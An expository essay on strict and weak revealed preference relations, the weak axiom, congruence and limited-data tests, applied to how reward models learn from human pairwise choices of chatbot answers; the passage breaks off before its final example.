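# Strict and weak revealed preference: what boundedly rational choices tell a reward learner about human values

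## What does a choice tell an observer about a person's values?

Revealed preference is a method for inferring what people prefer from what they choose. Economists have used it since 1938, at first to study what consumers buy at different prices. Developers of AI systems now make much the same inference when they show people two chatbot answers, record which one each person picks and train the system on the results. How much we can infer from these choices depends on how people made them, and people often choose without weighing every option.

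A woman at a canteen counter can choose soup, a salad or a sandwich, and she takes the soup. An observer who wants to know her tastes can interpret this choice in at least four ways. She may like the soup better than the other two. She may like it no less than the others, and have picked it over an equally good salad because she had to take something. She may have overlooked the salad and the sandwich because they were behind a stack of trays. Or she may have come to the soup first, found it acceptable and stopped looking.

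One lunch fits all four readings, but they have different implications for other days. If she likes the soup better, she will never take the salad when soup is also available. If she merely likes it no less, she may take the salad tomorrow without any change in her preferences. If she overlooked the other dishes, moving the trays could change her choice, and if she took the first acceptable dish, reversing the order of the counter could change it too. A cook who plans next week's menu around her tastes needs to know which reading is true, but can't tell from a record that contains only "soup".

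### Menus, choices and preferences

Choice theory, the branch of economics that studies such inferences, uses three basic terms. A menu, or choice set, is the set of options a person chooses from on one occasion. A choice function is a rule that gives the single option she chooses from each menu. A choice correspondence gives all the options she would be willing to choose from each menu, which may be more than one. (Some writers use "choice function" for both.) The observer at the counter has seen one value of a choice function and wants to know the correspondence. In *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, Rubinstein and Salant (2008) interpret a correspondence as containing every option the person chooses from a menu under some circumstance that the model leaves out. If the woman takes soup on cold days and the sandwich when she is late, both belong to the correspondence.

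Theorists usually suppose that a preference relation underlies a person's choices. For each pair of options, the relation specifies whether she finds the first at least as good as the second. She strictly prefers one option if she finds it at least as good as the other but not the reverse, and she is indifferent if she finds each at least as good as the other.

A person's preference relation is complete if she can compare every pair of options. People cannot always do this. *Preferences* (2006), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a person who cannot rank the extinction of the giant panda against the destruction of the pyramids at Giza.

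The relation is transitive if, whenever she finds A at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, she also finds A at least as good as C. The same entry gives a well-known counterexample with a thousand cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each of the others with one grain more than the cup before. A person who dislikes sugar cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so she is indifferent between them. Yet she strictly prefers the first cup to the last, so her indifference is not transitive.

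Her preferences are still acyclic, which is a weaker demand than transitivity: no chain of strict preferences leads back to where it began. A stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A has a cycle. If she will pay ten cents for any swap she likes, a dealer can give her C for her A, then B for C, then A for B, leaving her with the stamp she started with and thirty cents less. Cycles matter to an observer for the more basic reason that the collector, offered all three stamps, has no best one to pick. A complete and acyclic relation yields at least one best option in every finite menu.

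A preference relation rationalises a person's choices if the options they chose are always the best available under that relation. Choices rationalised in this technical sense are consistent with one another, but not necessarily wise.

### From felt utility to observed choices

Economists turned to choices because they had trouble observing anything else. In the 1870s, William Stanley Jevons and the other founders of modern demand theory explained purchases by utility, which they understood as a quantity of felt pleasure. Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure this quantity accurately and that social scientists should make do with rankings of better and worse. Most economists had accepted this by the middle of the twentieth century. But a ranking is still in the consumer's head, and in 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson proposed "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility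 analysis" by defining preference in terms of choice.

Samuelson's consumer chooses from a budget, which is everything she can afford at given prices. Suppose apples cost €1 and pears €2, and she spends €10 on four apples and three pears. She could have bought six apples and two pears for the same €10, so her purchase reveals a preference for the first basket over the second, and the observer doesn't need to ask how much she enjoys either fruit. The theory also requires her to be consistent, which means she may buy the second basket on another day only if the first has become too expensive for her. If both fruits later cost €1 and she pays €8 for six apples and two pears, she breaks this condition, because the first basket would have cost her €7.

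*Consistent Rationalizability* (Bossert, Sprumont and Suzumura, 2002) traces how revealed preference theory moved from budgets to other sets of options. Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen noticed that people find Samuelson's condition plausible because they picture somebody choosing between two things, which has nothing to do with budgets. Kenneth Arrow therefore suggested in 1959 that economists consider choices from all finite sets of options, which would greatly simplify the theory. Amartya Sen defended this approach in 1971 by asking why anyone would expect the axioms to hold for budgets but fail for other menus. He also showed that menus of two and three options are enough for Arrow's results.

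After Arrow, the theory applies to choices among canteen meals and job candidates as well as shopping baskets, but it requires a stronger assumption about the evidence. Few observers see a person choose from every pair and every triple of options, and Bossert and colleagues think that admitting all finite menus may be unsuitable for many applications.

Each of these changes, from felt utility to rankings and from rankings to choices, was meant to tie the theory more closely to what people can observe. In *The Road to Rationalization*, a history of consumer choice theory, Hands accepts that this was the motive but doubts that the changes achieved it, because economists never agreed on exactly what the observable content of any version was. They also never settled on a single version of revealed preference, which Hands (2014), in *Paul Samuelson and Revealed Preference Theory*, describes as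 a broad framework of several sharply different theories.

### Preferences in the mind and preferences in behaviour

Behaviourists and mentalists have long disagreed about what the word "preference" refers to. Behaviourists use it to summarise a pattern of choices. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who take this position, wrote in 2008 that "standard economics does not address mental processes". Mentalists hold that a preference is a state of mind that can help cause a choice, which is an action, and that people can choose something they don't prefer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists have largely declined to follow Samuelson in eliminating the mental aspect of preference.

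Rubinstein and Salant distinguish behavioural preferences from mental preferences. A person's behavioural preferences are the relation that rationalises her choices, if one exists. Her mental preferences are her attitudes towards the options, and these are what matter for her well-being. Rubinstein and Salant give two cases in which an observer would be wrong to equate the two kinds of preference.

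In the first case, a decision maker receives the files of two candidates, A and B, in alphabetical order. He prefers whatever is on top of the pile, so he ignores the files' contents and chooses A. The observer concludes that he thinks A is the better candidate, mistaking a preference about position for a preference about people.

The second case is deliberately extreme. A person has a clear idea of what would make her happy but, through some fault or a badly chosen rule of thumb, always does the opposite. Her choices are perfectly consistent, and a preference relation rationalises them, but it is her true ranking reversed. Such people need not be common for the example to show that consistent choices fit some ranking, which may not be the person's own. A behaviourist can answer that without choices the observer would have no evidence at all. That is a fair answer if the observer only wants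 to predict what she will do next. An observer who wants to act for her good must also make an assumption about how her choices relate to her mental preferences.

### Choosers with limited time and attention

The usual assumption is that people choose what they like best. To do this reliably, they would need complete information about the options, foresight about the consequences of each, and the ability to work out which is best. Herbert Simon, an American social scientist, argued in 1955 that economists should instead model people as having only the information and computational capacity they actually have. He called this alternative bounded rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* repeats his example of chess, in which a player who wanted to find the best move by exhaustive calculation would have to evaluate more positions than there are molecules in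 the universe. People who play chess must therefore choose their moves some other way.

They may be satisficing, Simon's word for examining options in turn and taking the first that reaches a threshold of acceptability. The woman who stopped at the soup was satisficing. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) surveys more than sixty years of work on the idea in economics, psychology and management.

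Simon also thought economists were wrong to shift their attention from reasoning to choice. He believed the decision process was too poorly understood to leave out of the models. This matters for revealed preference because the same choice can come from different procedures and mean something different in each.

A person can follow a fixed procedure and still make choices that no ranking fits. Rubinstein and Salant describe a traveller who picks a holiday resort in two steps. She first strikes out any resort that another one beats on both stars and price, then compares the rest by some more complicated rule. Suppose resort B has more stars than C and costs less, and her second rule picks A over B but C over A. When she is offered all three, she strikes out C because of B and then picks A. When she is offered only A and C, she picks C. An observer who assumes that she maximises, and so takes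 "chosen" to mean "better", infers from the first menu that A is better than C and from the second that C is better than A, even though she used the same procedure both times. Rubinstein and Salant conclude that observers should fit their rule of inference to the person's procedure. An observer who knows how the traveller chooses can recover both steps from her choices.

Some of these contradictions have causes other than limited rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a visitor who stays for tea at a friend's house when the only alternative is going home, but goes home when the friend offers him tea or cocaine. He learns something about the friend from the second offer, so tea in that house is no longer the same option. An observer who recorded only "tea" and "home" would think he had reversed his preference.

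### Learning a reward from choices

Chatbot developers have a version of Samuelson's problem. They want a system that gives good answers, but nobody can write a formula for a good answer. However, people can usually say which of two answers they prefer, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, a widely used method of training language models, starts from that ability.

The developers start with a language model that already produces text. They generate two answers to the same question and record which one a human labeller picks. From many such choices they fit a reward model, a function (usually a neural network) that gives each answer a number called its reward. They adjust this function until the answers labellers chose tend to have higher rewards than the answers they passed over. The common method uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that converts the difference between two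 rewards into the probability that a labeller picks one answer over the other. Finally, the language model generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point.

In choice theory, each comparison is a choice from a menu of two. Arrow remarked in 1951 that if people choose rationally, their choices from pairs determine their choices from every larger menu. A developer who collects only pairs relies on a similar assumption. The traveller with the three resorts shows how it can fail, because she picks A over B, B over C and C over A. No set of scores for the resorts can give the winner of every pair the higher score, so a reward model fitted to her choices must get at least one of them wrong.

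A labeller's choice between two long answers can be read in the same ways as the canteen lunch. She may find the first answer better. She may find them equally good and click on one because the form requires a click. She may have missed the paragraph that made the second answer better, or judged the first good enough and never finished the second. The data set contains the same entry in each case. That entry affects more than the pair she saw, because the reward model will score answers that no labeller has read, and training will push the language model towards whatever scores well. If labellers often pick the answer that looks thorough at a glance, the reward model can give answers higher scores for looking thorough.

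Anyone who infers values from choices, whether of fruit or of chatbot answers, therefore has to decide whether a person who picks x from a menu that also contains y thinks x is better than y, or only at least as good. They also have to decide whether either conclusion is justified if the person is an imperfect maximiser who overlooked y or stopped looking before she reached it.

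## How do the strict and weak relations differ, and when do they agree?

An observer who reads choices weakly gets one relation from them, and an observer who reads them strictly gets another. Let C(A) stand for all the options that a person would be willing to choose from menu A, and suppose that she is always willing to choose something. She bears the weak revealed preference relation, R, to x over y if she chooses x from at least one menu that also contains y. She bears the strict revealed preference relation, P, if she chooses x and rejects y from at least one menu that contains both. In symbols:

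- x R y if some menu A has x ∈ C(A) and y ∈ A.
- x P y if some menu A has x ∈ C(A), y ∈ A and y ∉ C(A).

Suppose the woman at the canteen would take either dish when the counter has only soup and salad. Then soup R salad and salad R soup, and this menu gives no P relation. If she would take only the soup, then soup P salad. Soup R salad also holds, because every pair in P belongs to R.

An observer can also get a strict relation out of R itself, by keeping only the pairs that run one way. The asymmetric part of R holds between x and y if x R y but not y R x. This takes more evidence than P does. One rejected salad is enough for soup P salad, whereas the asymmetric part also requires that she never chooses salad from any menu with soup on it. (On a full domain, which holds every finite menu, it is the same as the unambiguous choice relation P*.)

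The base relation uses only choices from pairs, and it relates x to y if x ∈ C({x, y}). Because a pair is a menu, the base relation is contained in R.

Border (2012) states in *Introductory Notes on Preference and Rational Choice* that the asymmetric part of the weak relation R always lies inside the strict relation P. Suppose x R y but not y R x. The chooser picked x from some menu that contained y. If she had also been willing to choose y from that menu, y R x would hold, so she must have rejected y, which gives x P y. The converse can fail because she may reject salad in favour of soup on one menu and choose salad from another that also has soup, in which case soup P salad and salad R soup both hold.

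### The weak axiom

The weak axiom of revealed preference, or WARP, excludes exactly this case. If she chooses x and rejects y from one menu, she never chooses y from a menu that contains x:

x P y implies not y R x.

If choices satisfy WARP, x P y rules out y R x, so P is the same relation as the asymmetric part of R. The converse also holds, because if the two relations are the same, x P y rules out y R x, which is WARP. The strict and weak readings therefore agree exactly when people's choices satisfy WARP.

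Writers use the name for more than one condition. Samuelson assumed that a consumer buys exactly one basket from each budget, and he described her as selecting one batch of goods over another. Once economists allowed several acceptable options per menu, they had to decide whether "selecting over" meant R or P. Border counts four ways of writing the axiom, two of which are equivalent. The weakest requires only that x P y rules out y P x. The strongest requires that x R y rules out y R x whenever x and y are different options, so a person violates it if she would take either of two dishes from one menu. The version above, which Arrow used in 1959, is stronger than the first and weaker than the second.

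In a 1950 footnote, Samuelson conceded that by excluding indifference he also excluded some realistic cases, and he described himself as "taking refuge in over-strong assumptions about regularity of curvature" (quoted in Bossert and Suzumura, *Consistency, Choice and Rationality*, 2009).

### Conditions on growing and shrinking menus

WARP compares any two menus. Amartya Sen worked with conditions that compare a menu with a larger or smaller one, which makes it easier to see how someone's choices violate the axiom.

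Condition alpha requires that an option chosen from a menu still be chosen when other options are removed, so if x ∈ C(A) and x ∈ B ⊆ A, then x ∈ C(B). In *Choice Functions and Revealed Preference*, Gray illustrates a violation with his own order at a shawarma counter. Offered vegetable, chicken and lamb, he asks for chicken. When the server tells him the lamb has run out, he switches to vegetable.

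Under condition beta, if two options are tied in a menu, adding more options leaves both in the choice set or removes both. Formally, if x and y are both in C(B), and A is a larger menu that contains B, then x ∈ C(A) exactly when y ∈ C(A). In Gray's example, a Sony and an LG television are a shop's joint top sellers until the shop adds another Sony model, after which the expensive Sony is the only top seller.

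Condition gamma requires that if x ∈ C(A) and x ∈ C(B), then x ∈ C(A ∪ B). For example, someone willing to take soup when the alternative is salad, and also when the alternative is a sandwich, should be willing to take soup when all three are available.

*On Locally Rationalizable Social Choice Functions* (Brandt and Dong, 2022) gives two equivalences for choices on a full domain. Choices satisfy both alpha and gamma exactly when some complete and acyclic relation rationalises them, a result from Sen (1971). They satisfy both alpha and beta exactly when some complete and transitive relation rationalises them. Transitivity is a stronger requirement than acyclicity, so choices that satisfy alpha and beta also satisfy gamma.

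### The Arrow–Sen theorem

The central result is that, on a full domain, a person satisfies WARP if and only if one complete and transitive ordering rationalises all her choices.

Suppose first that such an ordering exists, and that she chooses x and rejects y from some menu. Since y was not among the best options on the menu, some option w was strictly better than y. Since x was among the best, x is at least as good as w, so by transitivity x is strictly better than y. She will therefore never choose y from a menu that contains x, so WARP holds.

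Now suppose that WARP holds. The ordering we need turns out to be R.

1. R is complete, because every pair is a menu and she chooses something from it.
2. R is transitive. Take x R y and y R z, and look at the menu {x, y, z}. If she chooses z from it she must choose y as well, since otherwise z P y, which WARP forbids given y R z. If she chooses y she must choose x as well, by the same argument. She chooses something, so in every case she chooses x, and therefore x R z.
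3. R reproduces her choices. Whatever she chooses from a menu stands in R to everything on it, by definition. In the other direction, suppose x stands in R to everything on the menu but she rejects x. She chose some w instead, so w P x, and together with x R w this breaks WARP.

The ordering is also unique, because any complete ordering that rationalises her choices must match her choice from each pair. The proof that R is complete and transitive uses menus of at most three options, so Sen needed only the menus of two and three. If some of those menus are missing, the theorem can fail.

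If someone satisfies WARP on a full domain, the observer gets the same strict ranking whether he removes the ties from R or collects P directly.

### Four menus on which they disagree

Suppose the woman chooses among soup (x), salad (y) and a sandwich (z) as follows: C({x, y}) = {x, y}, C({x, z}) = {x}, C({y, z}) = {y} and C({x, y, z}) = {x}. In pairwise choices, she would take either soup or salad, and she takes each of them over the sandwich. When all three are available, she takes only the soup.

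From the pair {x, y}, the observer infers x R y and y R x, so R ranks soup and salad equally, both above the sandwich. From the triple, the observer infers x P y, so P ranks soup first, salad second and the sandwich third. Both rankings are complete and transitive, but each fails to match the choice from one menu.

| Menu | She chooses | Best under R | Best under P |
|---|---|---|---|
| soup, salad | soup or salad | soup or salad | soup |
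| soup, sandwich | soup | soup | soup |
| salad, sandwich | salad | salad | salad |
| soup, salad, sandwich | soup | soup or salad | soup |

She breaks WARP, because x P y and y R x. Alpha holds, since she still chooses soup from each smaller menu that contains it. Beta fails because soup and salad tie as a pair, but only soup remains acceptable when the sandwich is added. Gamma fails too, because she would choose salad from both of its pairs but not from the triple. The weakest version of the axiom holds, however, so an analyst who checked only whether P contradicts itself would find no violation.

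No other ranking would explain her choices. *Rational Choice on Arbitrary Domains* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2005) gives a general result, credited to Samuelson, that any relation whose top-ranked options are the chosen ones must contain R. Such a relation would rank salad at least as high as soup and the sandwich, so salad would be among the best of the three, but she rejects it. *Revealed Convex Preference* (2026) treats R and P together as an "order pair" and studies what holds in every suitable preference that extends the pair. Here no such preference exists, because none can rank soup both strictly above salad and level with it.

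Which relation is closer to her tastes depends on why she behaves this way, and the four menus are consistent with two explanations. The third tray may push the salad to the back of the counter, where she can't easily reach it. In that case the tie in R is right, and P reflects the position of the trays rather than her tastes. Or she may like soup slightly better but only think about it when there are three dishes, in which case P is right.

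### Two jobs for one axiom

*Disentangling Revealed Preference From Rationalization by a Preference* (Schenone, 2024) points out that WARP ensures both that the relation revealed by choices from pairs is a proper preference, meaning complete and transitive, and that this relation reproduces the choices from larger menus. Schenone gives a separate axiom for each property, which could help identify what fails when WARP does.

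- Axiom tau: if z ∈ C({z, y}) and C({x, z}) = {x}, then C({x, y}) = {x}. This holds exactly when the base relation is complete and transitive.
- Axiom rho: for any set of options B, x ∈ C(B ∪ {x, y}) exactly when x ∈ C({x, y}) and x ∈ C(B ∪ {x}). This holds exactly when the base relation rationalises the choices.

Tau and rho together are equivalent to WARP on a full domain. The canteen example satisfies tau but fails rho. Her choices from pairs give a ranking, but her choice from the triple doesn't fit it.

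In one of Schenone's examples, rho holds but tau fails. A traveller picks Amsterdam over Brussels, but would accept either option when choosing between Korea and one of those cities. Offered all three, she would accept Amsterdam or Korea. The base relation reproduces all these choices, which satisfies rho. But her indifference is not transitive, as tau requires, because she is indifferent between Korea and each city yet strictly prefers Amsterdam to Brussels.

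This traveller's choices show a weakness in P. She chose Korea and rejected Brussels from the full menu, so Korea P Brussels, but she would happily accept either when they are the only two options. She rejected Brussels because Amsterdam was also available. P ranks every chosen option above every rejected one, even though a single better option is enough to explain a rejection. R describes her preferences better in this case, since it ties Korea with Brussels and matches her choices from all four menus.

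Bandyopadhyay and Sengupta (1991) turn this observation into weaker axioms in *Revealed Preference Axioms for Rational Choice*. WARP requires that a chooser never pick a rejected option when any of the options chosen over it is available. The first weaker axiom requires this for at least one of those chosen options, rather than all of them, and is equivalent to rationalisation by a relation whose strict part is transitive but whose ties need not be. The second requires it for at least one option on the menu, chosen or not, and is equivalent to rationalisation by an acyclic relation. The traveller passes because she never accepts Brussels when she can have Amsterdam. The woman in the canteen fails even the second test, because she leaves the salad when soup and the sandwich are both available but is willing to take it when only one of them is.

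### Relations that change with the menu

The base relation and R are both weak relations, but they can differ. Suppose the woman picks soup over salad, salad over the sandwich and soup over the sandwich, yet accepts either soup or salad when she sees all three. Brandt and Dong use this pattern, which is nearly the reverse of the earlier one. The base relation ranks soup above salad, but R ranks them equally because she chose salad from a menu with soup on it. The two relations can differ only when alpha fails, as it does here. Under alpha, if she chooses x from a menu containing y, she also chooses x from the pair of x and y, so the base relation and R coincide.

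Brandt and Dong handle such choices by letting the relation depend on the menu. For a menu A, x is locally revealed preferred to y if she chooses x from some menu inside A that also contains y. When A is just the pair {x, y}, this gives the base relation. When A contains every option, it gives R. For menus in between, the local relation contains all of the base relation on A's options and nothing outside R. As the menu grows, the relation can only gain pairs, so a strict preference may turn into a tie, but not the reverse.

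These local relations reproduce all her choices exactly when she satisfies gamma, as Christopher Tyson first showed in 2008. (Other families of menu-dependent relations may do so too, with extra ties that don't affect the choices.) The local relations can therefore explain the choices of the person who stops distinguishing soup from salad on the larger menu, because she discriminates less finely when there are more options. They can't explain the choices of the woman in the four-menu example, because her tie between soup and salad becomes a strict preference on the larger menu. Brandt and Dong also describe the smallest set of additions that would make any given choices satisfy gamma. In her case, it adds salad to what she accepts from the triple, which matches R's prediction.

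### What a single pick hides

So far we have assumed that the observer knows every option the woman would be willing to choose, but usually he sees only what she took. Border notes that an experimenter can ask people to eliminate the options they would not choose and then treat the rest as chosen, but that shoppers' purchases and voters' ballots come with no such list. Watching for longer doesn't obviously solve the problem. If someone has a burrito on Monday, pasta on Tuesday and sushi on Wednesday, the observer may conclude that all three are acceptable choices from one menu, but the person may instead have chosen a single plan for the week.

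When the person picks a single option from each menu, the observer has a choice function, which can't show indifference. Every option she doesn't take counts as rejected, so R and P are the same relation between different options. If she picks one dish from a counter of ten, P ranks it above the other nine, even if she doesn't care which dish she gets. *Choice via AI* (2026) still uses this interpretation in a proof about single-valued choices, where it defines x as strictly preferred to y whenever the person picks x from {x, y}.

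Suppose she is indifferent between soup, salad and sandwich, and picks at random, once from each pair and once from the triple. There are 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 possible records, all equally likely. Only six satisfy WARP, one for each strict ranking of the three dishes. So the observer will find her inconsistent three times in four, and otherwise will infer a strict ranking that she doesn't have. With four dishes and all eleven menus of two or more, her chance of satisfying WARP falls to 1 in 864. If she instead settles every tie alphabetically, she always satisfies it, and the observer infers that she strictly prefers salad to sandwiches and sandwiches to soup.

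Ties seem to be common when people can report them. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) describes an experiment in which 138 participants each made 50 decisions and could choose several options from every menu. The design penalised choosing an option worse than another on the menu, and gave people reason to choose all the options only if they were indifferent between them. Utility maximisation was a good explanation of the behaviour of up to 72% of participants. Of these, 83% had at least one tie in the preferences that best matched their choices, and the average number of ties was more than three. This is one laboratory design, and fitting a best match involves some judgement, but forcing participants to pick one option per menu would have turned all of those ties into strict preferences.

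*Preference Identification* (2018) distinguishes strong from weak rationalisation. Strong rationalisation requires the chosen options to be exactly the best ones, which is appropriate if the observer knows that the person has chosen everything she might choose. Weak rationalisation is more cautious and requires only that the chosen options be among the best, so there may be other best options she has never chosen. However, indifference between all options weakly rationalises any record of choices, so under weak rationalisation, single picks alone can never show that she prefers soup to salad.

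Economists who study budgets get around this with a definition that Border associates with Hal Varian. They call one basket strictly preferred to another if the consumer bought it when the other cost strictly less. The shopper who spent €10 on four apples and three pears could have bought six apples and one pear for €8, then added a second pear with the change. Suppose she always prefers more fruit to less. The basket she bought is at least as good as six apples and two pears, which she likes better than six apples and one pear, so she strictly prefers her basket to the €8 one. This argument allows for ties, but it needs prices and a good of which more is always better, so it doesn't work for a canteen counter where every dish has the same price or for a choice between two chatbot answers.

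## What can be inferred when only some menus were observed?

The Arrow–Sen theorem needs a full domain, and the number of menus in that domain grows quickly with the number of options. De Clippel and Rozen (2021) note in *Bounded rationality and limited data sets* that ten options make 1,013 menus of two or more. Sen's shortcut still takes 165 of them (45 pairs and 120 triples). Collecting only the pairs would take less effort, but pairs alone cannot test the weak axiom.

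### Three pairs that form a cycle

Suppose the woman at the canteen takes soup (x) from {x, y}, salad (y) from {y, z} and the sandwich (z) from {x, z}, and each time would accept nothing else. Her choices satisfy WARP, because two menus can violate it only if they share at least two dishes, and any two of these menus share only one. Yet no ordering rationalises her choices, because it would have to put soup above salad, salad above the sandwich and the sandwich above soup.

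The contradiction appears when she chooses from all three dishes. If she accepts soup, she does so with the sandwich available, although she rejected soup when the sandwich was the only alternative. Accepting salad conflicts in the same way with her earlier choice of soup over salad, and accepting the sandwich conflicts with her choice of salad over the sandwich. Any choice from {x, y, z} therefore violates WARP, whether she accepts one dish or several. The proof of the Arrow–Sen theorem used this menu to show that R is transitive, which choices from pairs alone can't show.

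If an observer records one pick from each pair of options, WARP can't fail, no matter how many options there are, even if the person flips a coin every time. With three options, a coin-flipper produces one of eight equally likely records. Six of these match a strict ranking and two are cycles. With five options, only 120 of the 1,024 possible records match a ranking, and the rest, about 88%, contain a cycle.

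Comparisons of chatbot answers have this form whenever the data set has one label per pair. The only inconsistency they can show is a cycle, which requires comparisons that close a loop. A developer who collects a single pair of answers to each question never closes one. Nor does a developer who has labellers compare four answers in a line, the first with the second, the second with the third and the third with the fourth. Some ranking will fit either record, however carelessly the labellers clicked. (If several labellers judge the same pair, their votes may split, and the observer has to work with choice frequencies instead.)

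If the observer reads a cycle of picks strictly, the woman has no ranking of the three dishes. If he reads it weakly, he gets x R y, y R z and z R x. The only orderings that satisfy all three are those in which she is indifferent between the dishes.

### Axioms for chains of choices

An observer has to follow chains of choices across menus to find cycles. Hendrik Houthakker's strong axiom, from 1950, forbids every cycle in P for people who pick one option from each menu. For example, if x P y and y P z, the person never picks z from a menu that contains x. For a finite set of options, the axiom holds exactly when a strict ordering, one without ties, rationalises the picks.

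A strict ordering rules out cycles, since a cycle would rank some option above itself. For the converse, de Clippel and Rozen describe a test that also builds the ordering. The observer looks for an option that no other option beats in P, puts it at the top of a list, removes it and repeats the search among the rest, adding each new option below the last. If P has no cycles, the observer always finds one, and the finished list ranks every pick above the options the person passed over for it. With the three canteen pairs, the observer can't find a first option, because each dish loses once.

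Ties require a different axiom. Suppose the observer knows everything the woman would accept from each menu. She would accept either option when offered soup and salad, or salad and the sandwich, but only soup when offered soup and the sandwich. P contains only one comparison, soup over the sandwich, so it has no cycle, and WARP also holds. But no ordering fits these choices, because an ordering that ties soup with salad and salad with the sandwich must also tie soup with the sandwich.

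Marcel Richter's congruence axiom, from 1966, catches this case. Nishimura, Ok and Quah (2013) state it in *A Unified Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*: if a chain of R comparisons leads from x to y, and the person chooses y from a menu that contains x, she must choose x from it as well. In symbols:

x R … R y, y ∈ C(A) and x ∈ A imply x ∈ C(A).

Here the chain runs from the sandwich to salad to soup. She accepts soup when offered soup and the sandwich, so congruence requires her to accept the sandwich too, but she doesn't. Richter proved that, for any collection of menus, congruence holds exactly when a single complete and transitive ordering ranks the options chosen from each menu as the best ones there. WARP is the special case in which the chain has one link. If the person picks a single option from each menu, R and P are the same for any two distinct options, and congruence becomes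 the strong axiom.

In 1976, Kotaro Suzumura defined a relation, whatever its source, as consistent if no cycle of weak preferences contains a strict one. Consistency is weaker than transitivity, because someone who prefers x to y and y to z may leave x and z unranked, but may not rank z at or above x. It is stronger than acyclicity, because it also forbids cycles that mix strict preferences with ties.

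Bossert and Suzumura give two reasons why the condition matters. First, a person who accepts any swap for something at least as good is safe from a money pump, such as the stamp dealer's, exactly when her preferences satisfy the condition. If they violate it, the dealer can lead her through the ties without charge and make her pay for a single strict step. Second, the condition is necessary and sufficient for the existence of an ordering that preserves every weak and strict comparison in the relation. An observer whose incomplete relation satisfies the condition can therefore leave its gaps open and still know that a compatible complete ordering exists.

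But that ordering may not reproduce the choices. On the four menus where R and P disagreed, R tied soup and salad above the sandwich. R is consistent there, yet the woman rejected salad when she saw all three dishes. An ordering that extends R keeps R's one-way comparisons strict, but it can reproduce her choices only if it keeps every comparison in P strict. When WARP holds, R's one-way comparisons are the same as the comparisons in P, so congruence is equivalent to WARP together with Suzumura consistency of R.

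### Adding a ranking from outside the data

When single picks are read weakly, indifference between all options fits any of them, so the observer needs a further assumption to find inconsistency. For purchases, that assumption is again that people prefer more to less. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, survey the tests built on it. The main one is the generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. It forbids any cycle of baskets in which the consumer bought each basket when the next cost no more, and bought at least one when the next cost strictly less. GARP has the same form as Suzumura's condition, except that prices determine which steps are strict. Sydney Afriat showed in 1967 that a finite record of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some continuous and strictly increasing utility function ranks each purchase among the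 best affordable baskets.

*A Comprehensive Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Nishimura, Ok and Quah, 2016) extends Afriat's approach to options without prices. It replaces "more is better" with any reflexive and transitive dominance relation, a ranking that the observer thinks everyone accepts and that may leave some pairs unranked. The observer adds these comparisons to R. The choices pass if, whenever y strictly dominates x, no chain in the combined relation leads from x to y. Whichever menus were observed, the choices pass exactly when some ordering respects dominance and ranks every pick among the best options in its menu.

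Suppose everyone prefers a large soup to a small one at the same price. A woman chooses the small soup over salad one day and salad over the large soup on another. Her two choices form no loop by themselves, so they would pass any consistency test that ignored the dominance of the large soup over the small one. They fail once that relation is included, because the small soup is at least as good as salad, salad is at least as good as the large soup, and the large soup is better than the small one.

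A developer could apply the same idea to two chatbot answers that are identical except for an arithmetic error in one. If labellers pick the flawed answer over a third answer, and the third over the correct one, their choices conflict with the weak reading, even though nobody compared the two versions directly. This test works only if the developer is right that everyone would prefer the correct version.

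### What all the fitting orderings share

The observer may learn little even from choices that pass all of these tests. Suppose he treats each pick as a strict preference and has seen the woman take soup over salad and soup over the sandwich. Two strict orderings fit, one with salad in second place and one with the sandwich there. He has learned that she likes soup best, but not how she ranks the other two against each other. If he had instead seen her take soup over salad and salad over the sandwich, only one strict ordering would fit, and he could infer that she prefers soup to the sandwich without seeing her choose between them.

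An observer can infer a comparison only if every ordering that fits the observed choices includes it. If the strong axiom holds, every fitting strict ordering ranks x above y exactly when a chain of P comparisons leads from x to y. Without such a chain, adding "y above x" to P creates no cycle, so some fitting ordering ranks y above x. If he allows ties and knows everything she would accept, he can infer that x is at least as good as y from a chain of R comparisons. He can infer that x is strictly better only if at least one link in such a chain also belongs to P.

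Outside assumptions can allow further inferences. If the woman takes a small soup over salad and the observer knows that she likes large soups better than small ones, he can infer that she strictly prefers a large soup to salad, even on the weak reading of her choice.

For consumer purchases, Nishimura and colleagues prove that such chains yield exactly the comparisons on which all continuous and increasing utility functions that fit the data agree. Hal Varian's earlier version of the problem, from 1982, also required utility to be concave, which implies that a mixture of two equally good baskets is at least as good as either. That assumption lets an observer infer more. But if the baskets are payoffs in different states of the world, a person who enjoys risk may prefer either of two lopsided baskets to an even mixture of them, so some of the additional inferences about her may be false.

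An observer who wants to predict choices may need to settle on one ordering. Nishimura and colleagues show how to find one that ranks as few unchosen options as possible among the best in the observed menus. It ranks an unchosen option among the best only if a chain leads from that option to something the person chose. Every other ordering that fits the data and the dominance relation must also rank those options among the best.

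The pairwise comparisons in reward-learning data can leave much of a labeller's ranking undetermined. If she picks the better of two answers to each of two questions, six of the 24 strict rankings of the four answers fit her picks. These six agree only on the two pairs she judged. A reward model fitted to her picks will still score all four answers, and the rest of its ranking comes from its designers' assumptions.

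### Theories that fit only the menus in the data

An ordering that fits the observed choices also ranks at least one option as best in every other finite menu. But De Clippel and Rozen warn that a theory of bounded rationality can fit all the observed choices even though no choice from some unobserved menu is compatible with it.

Suppose the theory is that a person picks an option that no other option on the menu beats, under a relation that may contain cycles. The choices in the three-pair cycle all fit a relation in which soup beats salad, salad beats the sandwich and the sandwich beats soup. But when all three dishes are on the menu, each loses to another, so she has nothing to pick. De Clippel and Rozen therefore count observed choices as consistent with a theory only if one can add choices from all the unobserved menus without violating the theory.

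Their main example uses a theory of limited attention by Yusufcan Masatlioglu and colleagues (2012). In this theory, a person has a strict ranking and picks the best option in her consideration set, the part of the menu that she actually examines. If an option she overlooked disappears, she still examines the same options as before. De Clippel and Rozen suppose that an observer has seen six choices:

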